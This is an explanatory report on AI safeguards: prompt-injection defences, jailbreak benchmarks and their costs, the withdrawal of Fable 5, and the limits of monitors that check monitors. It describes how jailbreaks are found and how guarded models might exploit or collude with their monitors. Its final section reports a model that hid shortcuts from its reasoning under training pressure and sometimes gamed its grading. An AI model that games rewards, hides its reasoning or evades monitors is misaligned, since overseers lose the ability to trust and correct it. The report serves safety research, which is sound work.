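With its rules switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack in Garby and colleagues' completed runs but finished only 18 of 48 runs of the ordinary banking tasks. Without the rules, it finished about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a larger set of AgentDojo tasks. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 but let a few attacks through. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

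*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) instead calls CaMeL's drawbacks "comparatively modest" and says they should shrink as models get better at planning. Better planning should help when the program was badly written, but not when the task itself breaks a rule. For example, if a user wants the agent to pay a bill whose account number appears only in a file, a rule against paying account numbers from files makes the task impossible.

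Garby and colleagues' system lets the planning model declare in its program, before the untrusted data is read, that a particular value may be used despite its label. Their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without rules, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

Simpler restrictions have fewer drawbacks. An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads hostile text and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and recommends removing one of the three, usually the last. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2026, limits outgoing requests. A planted instruction can still make an answer wrong, but the attacker will find it much harder to get the user's data out. OpenAI's head of security recommends the mode only for people at higher risk, because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

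In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Better rules wouldn't solve this problem, because a rule based on where data comes from can only forbid all such payments or allow them all. To judge from the contents whether a file is forged, a model would have to read them, and the forger could then include instructions for that model too.

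## How guarded systems hold up under attack

Two groups of testers can reach very different conclusions about the same guarded system. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tried 1,500 prepared jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found none that worked reliably. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that before the GPT-5.6 models launched, the UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks the institute reported, which may explain part of the difference. The method probably explains much of the rest, because the institute's experts could keep changing their attacks until one worked.

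### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A static test uses attacks that the testers prepare in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts the attack after seeing how the system reacts. Timm and colleagues count a test as adaptive only if the attacker gets this feedback. The test is still static if a program rewrites an attack once without seeing any reply, or sends a follow-up message fixed beforehand.

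Static tests are easy to run and put every system through the same attacks, so they are good for comparisons. But defences that stop nearly every attack in a fixed set have often failed against attackers who adapt. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single-message attacks with attacks over several turns. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.2% of the single-message attacks and 11.2% of the longer ones succeeded. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 2.7% and 24.7%. Three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than the single messages, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of result into the other.

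### Rates, hours and money

A success rate per attempt can make a system look safer than it is. In November 2026, the security company Gray Swan held a contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but 26% of the participants broke a model at least once. Attempts on the most resistant model succeeded 0.3% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 on average to break that model, and a program can send that many in an afternoon.

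Testers can instead measure the time or money an attacker needs to succeed. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but the result depends on the attacker's skill and tools.

Evaluators also have to decide whether a single forbidden answer counts as success or only a universal jailbreak does. The cut-off for a universal jailbreak varies. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75% of the requests in a subject, while Anthropic's bounties offered their top reward for answers to every question. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* concludes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models.

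A single benchmark can test some models with monitors and others without. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests closed models through their makers' own services, with whatever monitors those include, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the monitor out, but a difference in scores between closed and open-weight models may come from the monitor rather than the model.

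### The AI Security Leaderboard

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. They built a program that can combine the techniques in over 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

The team tested attacks using 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests whose content is dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and half openly stated a harmful aim. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per subject. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72 requests in that subject.

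| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

An attack in this table counts as universal if it reached 75% in at least one subject. Against Grok, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's attacks were universal. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any one model, so someone who did might find even more universal attacks.

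The cost estimates multiply three numbers:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts needed to test each attack

If an attempt costs 5 cents, one attack in 50 works and each attack takes 20 attempts to test, finding one that works costs 0.05 × 50 × 20 = $50. The estimate therefore depends on how efficiently the attacker is assumed to search. For Gemini, the median cost across subjects was $3,300 if the attacker tests every attack in full, but $393 if the attacker first screens each one on eight requests, as the team did. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in cybersecurity, while the paper's more elaborate estimate is $206. The lower figure seems to be the team's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The higher figure is the cost of finding and confirming a single jailbreak,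 allowing for the fact that many jailbreaks are near-copies of one another.

FAR.AI's $14,000 figure is a lower bound on the cost of a successful attack, not a measured price. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would work, so an attacker would need at least about 330 tries on average. FAR.AI converted a limit of this kind into dollars and gives the same figure wherever random search found nothing, so we can't use the figure to tell whether Claude or GPT is harder to break.

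One of those blanks is biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The paper therefore does not support the announcement's statement that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain.

The automatic graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that people recognised, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The zeros for Claude and GPT are still fairly credible as results of this test, because people who checked 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models found no successful jailbreaks. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers from any model were accurate.

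Timm and colleagues credit the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, including the classifiers Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. This explanation is plausible, but they tested each system only as its company sells it, not with the monitors switched off. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the resistance came from the monitors and how much from training the guarded model to refuse.

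### What the minimal standard requires

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the results. It requires that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks can reliably get a model to give usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. It doesn't require a monitor, so a developer could in principle meet it through training alone.

Timm and colleagues discuss monitors only in their recommendations. They advise developers to monitor the model's private reasoning and activations, and to put independent filters on requests and answers. The filters should be able to decode common codes and take the whole conversation into account. Since attackers can often get around a filter that reads only text, they recommend it as one layer among several.

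A model that meets the standard has withstood a set of static attacks in a chat. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues considered too expensive to run at this scale. It also leaves out other kinds of harm, and the tests didn't cover models working as agents. The result is "not a certificate of safety", according to the announcement.

FAR.AI promised to add new models as companies release them, but on 11 November 2026 its announcement still listed only the original four. Gray Swan has tested newer models with its own set of jailbreaks. Single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Because these rates are for single attempts, they can't be placed on FAR.AI's scale.

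### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, a leading model, was taken off the market because of a single reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released it on 9 June together with Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, a use that its classifiers were supposed to block. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

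The US government learned of the report and on 12 June placed both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with a retrained classifier.

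Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed no capability unique to its strongest models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the small, much older Claude Haiku 4.5. In Anthropic's view, the jailbreak unlocked probably harmless requests that Fable's classifiers block as a safety margin, but not dangerous ones.

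The government treated the matter as one of national security. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that it feared hostile actors could get past the safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quotes US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Lutnick reportedly wrote to Anthropic that it had agreed to proactively detect and address the models' security risks.

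The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the code in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what the same method might have gotten Fable to produce with more work, because Fable could do things the other models couldn't. But a classifier that fails on a borderline request won't necessarily fail on a plainly dangerous one. Anthropic later let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities, which fits its view that such searches posed limited danger.

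Anthropic responded by proposing a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. Such a scale could keep a minor jailbreak from causing as much alarm as a universal one, provided companies and governments agree on the scores.

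### What a patch proves

Anthropic reports that the retrained classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company trained the classifier to stop that attack, so the result shows that the repair worked, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop a reworded version or an attack that works differently.

A developer can learn more by keeping some variants of the attack out of the training data and testing the new classifier on them. Better still, it can let the people who found the first jailbreak try again. Government testers examined both versions of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says the testers considered them extraordinarily strong, but it gives no figures.

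The patched classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If developers broaden the classifier slightly after every newly reported jailbreak, the false alarms add up, while attackers switch to methods it still misses.

OpenAI similarly reproduces each reported jailbreak, repairs the weakness and tests again. But according to Penligent, the AI Security Institute expected further red-teaming of GPT-5.6 to uncover similar jailbreaks.

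### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports its newest tests of a leading model, run with the cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Both GPT-6 models successfully attacked a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. The result does not measure the safeguards' strength, but it does indicate how much depends on them.

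The most recent figures on safeguards are for GPT-5.6, where some universal jailbreaks took only hours to develop. These jailbreaks kept working throughout long agentic tasks and apparently didn't make the model less capable. An attacker who gets past this kind of safeguard may therefore be able to use the model's full capabilities.

The institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 (released earlier in 2026) that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Timm and colleagues later found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, making it a second model that withstood the static test after experts had broken an earlier version of its safeguards.

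Older figures show that safeguards can improve quickly. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported a 40-fold increase in the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, by the head of the institute's red team (Davies, 2025), gives the times as about ten minutes and seven hours. The institute had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated attack that produces them even against the best-defended systems.

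The gains were uneven. In Davies's figures, jailbreaking a model took about five hours for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. One would expect this difference if monitors help, because companies have concentrated their strictest ones on weapons. Differences in the models' general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks, so a company can't count on its next model being harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

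Seven hours is less than one working day for an expert. A beginner would probably need much longer to find the same jailbreak, but could use it within minutes if the expert published it.

### Making attacks more expensive

A company can also make attacks harder or more expensive without improving the monitor's verdicts. Attackers usually fail many times before they find a jailbreak. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one case in which the institute's red team had a program send thousands of prompts before the model complied. A company can penalize those failures by banning accounts and charging for refused requests.

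Suppose that an attacker needs *n* attempts and that the monitor flags nearly all of them. Let *c* be the price of an attempt, *k* the number of flags after which the company closes an account, and *a* the cost of opening a new one. The attacker then pays about

cost = *n* · *c* + (*n* / *k*) · *a*

At 5 cents each, 5,000 attempts cost $250. If the company closes an account after 20 flags and a new one costs $20, the attacker also needs 250 accounts. That raises the total to $5,250, which is 21 times as much, even though the monitor is no harder to fool.

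An honest user would seldom notice. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 5,000 requests gets two or three flags, far fewer than 20. But a virologist could get 20 flags in a week.

Anthropic charges for some refused requests because, if they were free, *c* would be close to zero and an attacker with many accounts could search almost without limit. At 5 cents per refusal, an honest user would pay 5 cents for each false alarm, while the attacker in the example would pay $250 in total. That won't deter a government or a rich criminal group. Charging works better combined with bans, which account for most of the cost in the example.

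Neither measure does much against someone who already has a working jailbreak and needs only a few attempts. Developers therefore try to find jailbreaks before attackers do. When Fable returned, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report them. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics chip time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years.

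Making one company's model more expensive to jailbreak can also send attackers to another company's model. FAR.AI estimates that someone who gives up on Fable after spending thousands of dollars could find a universal jailbreak for Grok for $58, though it would be useful only if Grok were capable enough to help.

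## Who checks the monitor

Bans and charges make attacks more expensive, but the monitor remains as easy to fool as before. Armstrong and Gorman had a remedy in their 2022 post, "a prompt evaluator for the prompt evaluator", to catch attacks aimed at the first one. They didn't say what would protect the second evaluator, and the same reasoning calls for a third. One reader, Dan Foygel, commented that anything smart enough to detect malicious intent is also complex enough for malicious people to fool. Another, rpglover64, didn't see why aligning the supervisor would be any easier than aligning the model it supervises. (Aligning a model means getting it to pursue what its developers intend.)

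Their objection can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. To judge reliably whether a text or an action is dangerous, a monitor has to understand it about as well as the guarded model does.
2. A monitor that understands so much raises the same two questions as the guarded model: whether it does what its developers want (alignment), and whether somebody can fool it (robustness).
3. A further monitor that checks the first one also has to understand what it judges, so it raises both questions again.

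It follows that however many monitors are added, the system's safety still depends on some unchecked model. A second monitor could catch most of what the first one misses, but it couldn't guarantee safety. This conclusion requires all three premises. In subjects where judging is easier than doing, a simple model that people can test thoroughly may be able to guard a more capable one without a further monitor.

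### Where judging is easier than doing

In the game of 24, players combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, the answer is 8 / (3 − 8/3). Most people need a while to find it but only a few seconds to check it. Language models can also benefit from this difference. Seth Herd's *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* cites Tree of Thoughts, a method in which GPT-4 proposes several partial solutions, rates them and continues from the best. This raised GPT-4's success rate at the game from 4% to 74%. The model itself did not change, so its ability to judge partial solutions made up for much of its weakness at finding them.

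Monitors have a similar advantage when they only need to recognise a subject. A monitor that blocks questions about designing toxic molecules doesn't have to know whether the guarded model's design would work.

Judging whether something is dangerous becomes harder than making it when somebody hides the danger on purpose. Patrick Leask, another reader of Armstrong and Gorman's post, thought it much easier to make a malicious prompt look innocent than to tell whether an innocent-looking prompt has a malicious purpose. The same is true of programs, because someone who plants a flaw in 10,000 lines of code needs only one good hiding place, while a reviewer has to rule out all of them.

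Sometimes an action causes harm that nobody can foresee. Ball and colleagues argue from their theorem about answers that the only way to judge some actions may be to carry them out, which is too late for a monitor. The first premise is therefore true for some tasks and false for others, and an attacker will prefer the tasks where it is true.

### The equal-capability dilemma

Ball and colleagues use the first two premises to pose a dilemma for anyone who wants to guard an untrusted model with a filter. If the filter has much less computing power than the model, the model may be able to do things the filter can't follow, as in the constructions behind their theorems. If the filter is equally powerful, somebody has to align it too, and they could then use it in place of the untrusted model.

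The second half of the dilemma applies only when the developer distrusts the guarded model. When Armstrong and Gorman had one copy of ChatGPT screen prompts for another, the threat came from the user. The two copies were equally trustworthy, and the developer still needed one of them to answer questions.

Even when an agent is under suspicion, an equally capable monitor may not be able to replace it. A monitor that took over the agent's work would no longer be an independent check, just as an auditor who became a company's finance director could no longer independently audit its accounts. It would also need the agent's tools, which would give it more ways to do harm than it has when it only returns a score. A monitor may be cheaper to run than an agent, because an agent might try hundreds of approaches before it proposes a step, whereas the monitor only has to judge the proposal.

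### A monitor without goals

Ball and colleagues aimed their dilemma at "Scientist AI", which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a system that understands the world without trying to change it. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act, and goals, meaning preferences for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and it could only return probabilities. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

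The proposed system has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions. To guard an agent, it would estimate the chance that a proposed action does harm:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(harm | theory, action)

The estimate averages over all the theories, weighting each by how probable the data make it. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one gives the action an 80% chance of causing harm and the other gives it none. The estimate is then 40%, and a cautious threshold blocks the action. A model trained in the ordinary way could settle on just one of the theories, and if that theory predicts no harm, the model confidently approves the action. The system would treat an ambiguous safety rule the same way, by considering every plausible interpretation.

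Bengio and colleagues accept the first premise, since they require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. They also suggest using one Scientist AI to check another. Ball and colleagues object that if the design makes the system trustworthy, it is unclear why it needs a second instance. The 2025 paper does give a reason, which is that an honest predictor can still be misused. It would answer accurately if a user asked for help with a biological weapon, or wrote a program that repeatedly queried it for an agent's next action and then took that action.

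The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody should need an untrusted agent if a trustworthy system of equal intelligence exists. Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build such agents anyway, so the guardrail is meant for a world where companies have already taken that risk. They also say that stronger guarantees would probably require constraining the agent's own design, and that turning a Scientist AI into an agent would be a good starting point. This partly concedes the objection, because the trusted system would then do the work itself.

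None of this existed when they wrote. As a short-term measure, they planned to fine-tune an ordinary language model to explain and estimate risks. This guardrail would have the same weaknesses as other monitors built from language models.

### Removing the reason to mislead

LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, published a fuller answer in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026). The paper describes an attempt to train the predictor so that it never acquires an incentive to mislead anyone, rather than adding another monitor to check it.

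The predictor's design has two main features. First, its training data separate facts from things people have said. If someone writes that the Earth is flat, the predictor learns that this person wrote it and has to explain why, and one possible explanation is that the person is wrong. This is supposed to stop the predictor from copying human beliefs and aims. Second, the predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, and training never rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer. Developers are not even allowed to choose between two versions based on which had better effects in use.

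The predictor also serves as its own guardrail. Before releasing an answer, a separate program asks it how likely some specified harm is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. The program compares the two probabilities as log-odds:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

rise = logit P(harm | answer released) − logit P(harm | answer withheld)

The program withholds an answer if it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would block an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, a rise of about 1.1 in log-odds. It would allow an increase from 50% to 50.2%, a rise of only 0.008, although both add 0.2 percentage points. Thirty answers with a rise of 0.1 each could also pass, and together they would multiply the odds of harm by about 20 if their effects added up. Bengio and colleagues leave it to whoever builds a real system to keep the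 total within limits.

All this depends on the predictor giving honest estimates of harm. The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even behind its guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* · *R*

If a huge number of predictors with random settings were sorted into groups by their score on the training objective, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

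The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety case depends on whether *C* and *R* are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. The team argues that *R* is small because serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together, and that *C* is small because training contains no signal that favours such mistakes. Researchers could refute the claim about *R* by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but a failed search wouldn't prove it.

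One of their examples shows what is in dispute. A predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and 100 users come to severe harm because it misjudges 100 critical messages to each of them. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The team calls this only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single false belief, for instance that gradual pressure on a vulnerable person is harmless, could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of the predictors in a group held that belief, that 1% would be dangerous. Training should penalise the belief if the data contain enough evidence against it. The argument is therefore much more convincing for harms that need many unrelated mistakes than for harms that could follow from one.

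If its assumptions hold, the design answers the alignment half of the second premise. It doesn't settle the robustness half, because the safety argument doesn't cover hostile queries or prompt injection. The team expects some protection, since the predictor would treat a planted instruction as something somebody wrote and not as a command. However, the paper only states requirements for the software that must sort text this way, not a finished method.

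LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". Fortune (2026) had reported in January that Bengio was "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. *AI Safety* (2026) is more cautious about relying on the predictor alone and recommends adding different kinds of controls that are at least partly independent of it.

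### Godzilla and Mega-Godzilla

A reader of Armstrong and Gorman's post asked whether their monitor was a "Godzilla strategy". The phrase comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who in 2022 compared plans to control one AI with another to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He argued that Tokyo's mayor should refuse even if advisers have an answer to every problem anyone can name, because something nobody thought of will go wrong and the plan has no room for error. Similarly, he argued, fixing the known problems of AI oversight can make people too confident in it.

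Many people replied that engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts all the time. Some computer memory, for example, corrects any single wrong bit in a block and detects any two. Wentworth answered that such memory relies on a mathematical theory of errors that engineers understand very well, and that AI oversight has nothing comparable. Another difference is that memory errors are mostly random, whereas an attacker looks for inputs that the monitor can't judge.

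Others replied that an extra safeguard must help unless it fails in exactly the same cases as the existing ones. But the benefit can run out quickly. Suppose that 1% of attacks get past every monitor a company could add, and that each monitor independently misses 10% of the rest. One monitor lets through 10.9% of attacks, two let through 2.0% and three 1.1%, but adding more can't reduce the share below 1%. Each new monitor does raise the old questions again, so the third premise is right, but the second monitor can still be well worth having.

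Wentworth added that a safeguard helps only if it doesn't make failure more likely in some other way. If a monitor halves the risk of each task, and the company then trusts the monitored model with three times as many risky tasks, total risk rises by half.

He also said he was mainly criticising plans in which one AI's control over another is the primary safeguard. He thought a monitor might be viable as an addition to a plan that had already solved the hard parts of alignment by other means. This narrows the disagreement, because developers such as Anthropic use monitors alongside refusal training and other safeguards. The monster comparison also fits most current monitors badly, because a small classifier that can only return a score may fail to stop a dangerous model but won't cause the destruction itself.

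### A chain of policemen

One reply proposed starting with a weak model instead of a powerful one (in the analogy, an ordinary Tokyo policeman instead of Godzilla). People understand the weak model and can check its work. It helps to train a slightly more capable model, which trains the next one, and so on. If a model can't find a way to make a trustworthy successor, it reports this and the chain stops.

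Wentworth thought that a hundred levels would only make sure that something went wrong. If each of 100 steps preserves trust with a probability of 99%, and the steps are independent, the whole chain holds with a probability of

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If each step is 99.9% reliable, the chance that the whole chain holds rises to 90%. The proposal's defender replied that there could be many interlinked chains, so one corrupt policeman wouldn't matter much. Suppose every step would fail without checks, and each step has two independent checks that each miss 1% of failures. The chain would still hold 99% of the time. But if both checks missed the same failures, the second would add nothing. This is a risk because the policemen in such a chain learn from one another.

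A chain of monitors needs a first link that people can check themselves, and sampling alone is a weak check. Suppose a monitor has passed a million exchanges, and people carefully read 3,000 of them chosen at random and find nothing harmful. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the million are harmful, but that could still mean up to about 1,000 harmful exchanges. Planted test cases give more information about rare attacks if they resemble the real ones.

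### Review by a fresh instance

Herd proposes a less ambitious check for agents. Before an agent acts, the program gives its plan to a copy of a language model that hasn't seen the conversation. This copy has to describe how the plan could fail and its worst possible side effect. Other copies then estimate how likely each problem is, and the program averages their estimates. If a problem is too severe or too likely, the agent has to revise the plan or ask a person.

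The new instance hasn't followed the discussion, like an outsider brought in to review a committee's decision, so only bias or planted instructions in the description of the plan can influence it. An instance that deliberately produced a harmful plan would have to outsmart several others. Herd also expects developers to adopt such reviews willingly, because the same review can look for both harm and reasons the plan wouldn't work.

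This only partly meets the second premise. Research on correlated errors suggests that a fresh instance has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the plan, and it may misunderstand the user's goal in the same way. Herd doesn't consider the review reliable enough to be an agent's only safeguard. He also warns that the people who run the system will be tempted to weaken a review that costs too much or rejects too many plans. Developers may gradually choose a reviewer that objects less, even if the agent never learns to get around its reviewer.

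### When the guarded model is the adversary

Most of the attackers described so far were people. A guarded model that worked against its monitor would be a different kind of opponent. It writes the text that the monitor reads, and it could behave well until an important moment. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, the two might cooperate.

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses this problem for all "helper" models, which developers use to train or check a main model. The risk depends on whether the main model is able to exploit the helper and whether it has an incentive to. More computing power and more knowledge of the helper increase the ability. The incentive is greatest when the helper's verdicts serve as rewards in training. The article gives its own subjective ratings, including these:

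| Use of the helper | Main model's ability to exploit it | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its scores are the reward in training | Medium | High | High |
| Main model learns by copying examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Helper only tests the main model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The failure in the top row can happen even if the main model has no bad intentions. Training makes whatever the helper scores highly more common, including any bad behaviour it scores highly by mistake.

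Making a monitor more capable may not protect it from attack. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go. Their program used less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo, yet it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Go is a narrow task, and a language model may have different weaknesses, but the result counts against the idea that a monitor is safe once it is as capable as its opponent. In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve this kind of vulnerability before AI transforms society.

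A reader objected that ordinary training with human feedback can tolerate a vulnerable helper. If the main model finds an answer that the helper overrates, that answer will appear among the answers that people review. They will mark it down, and the helper will learn from the correction. The helper only has to be right about the kinds of answers that the main model currently gives. A less robust helper would therefore need more human corrections, but wouldn't necessarily cause a disaster.

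One of FAR.AI's researchers agreed up to a point, since the developer releases the main model and not the helper. But the number of corrections could become impractically large, and people might give them too late. By then, training might have strengthened an unwanted tendency in the main model, and further corrections might teach it to hide the tendency instead of removing it. The researcher suggested going back to the version from before the mistake, correcting the helper and training again from there.

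The objection is convincing where people can recognise a bad answer and a few bad answers do little damage. It is much less convincing when a monitor has to stop a single irreversible action, or when the answers deceive the human reviewers too.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes how training made a model's behaviour harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this text for signs of trouble. In one training run that penalised shortcuts, Google accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

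This doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone. The penalty discouraged writing about shortcuts, and a model can avoid it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by leaving them out of its reasoning. Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in separate tests that tempted it to, though on rare occasions during training it tried to game its grading.

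Training the guarded model on a monitor's verdicts makes those verdicts less reliable as evidence of how the model behaves. One solution is to keep a separate monitor whose verdicts never enter training. Even then, as FAR.AI points out, developers put some pressure on the model to pass a test when they use that test to decide whether to abandon a training run or change its settings.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of models with a hidden fault and never flags a sound one, and a developer repeats the training until a model passes. If one training run in ten produces a faulty model, only about 1% of the models that pass are faulty. If nine runs in ten do, the figure rises to 47% with the same monitor. Repeating the training until a model passes is therefore a poor substitute for finding out what causes the fault.
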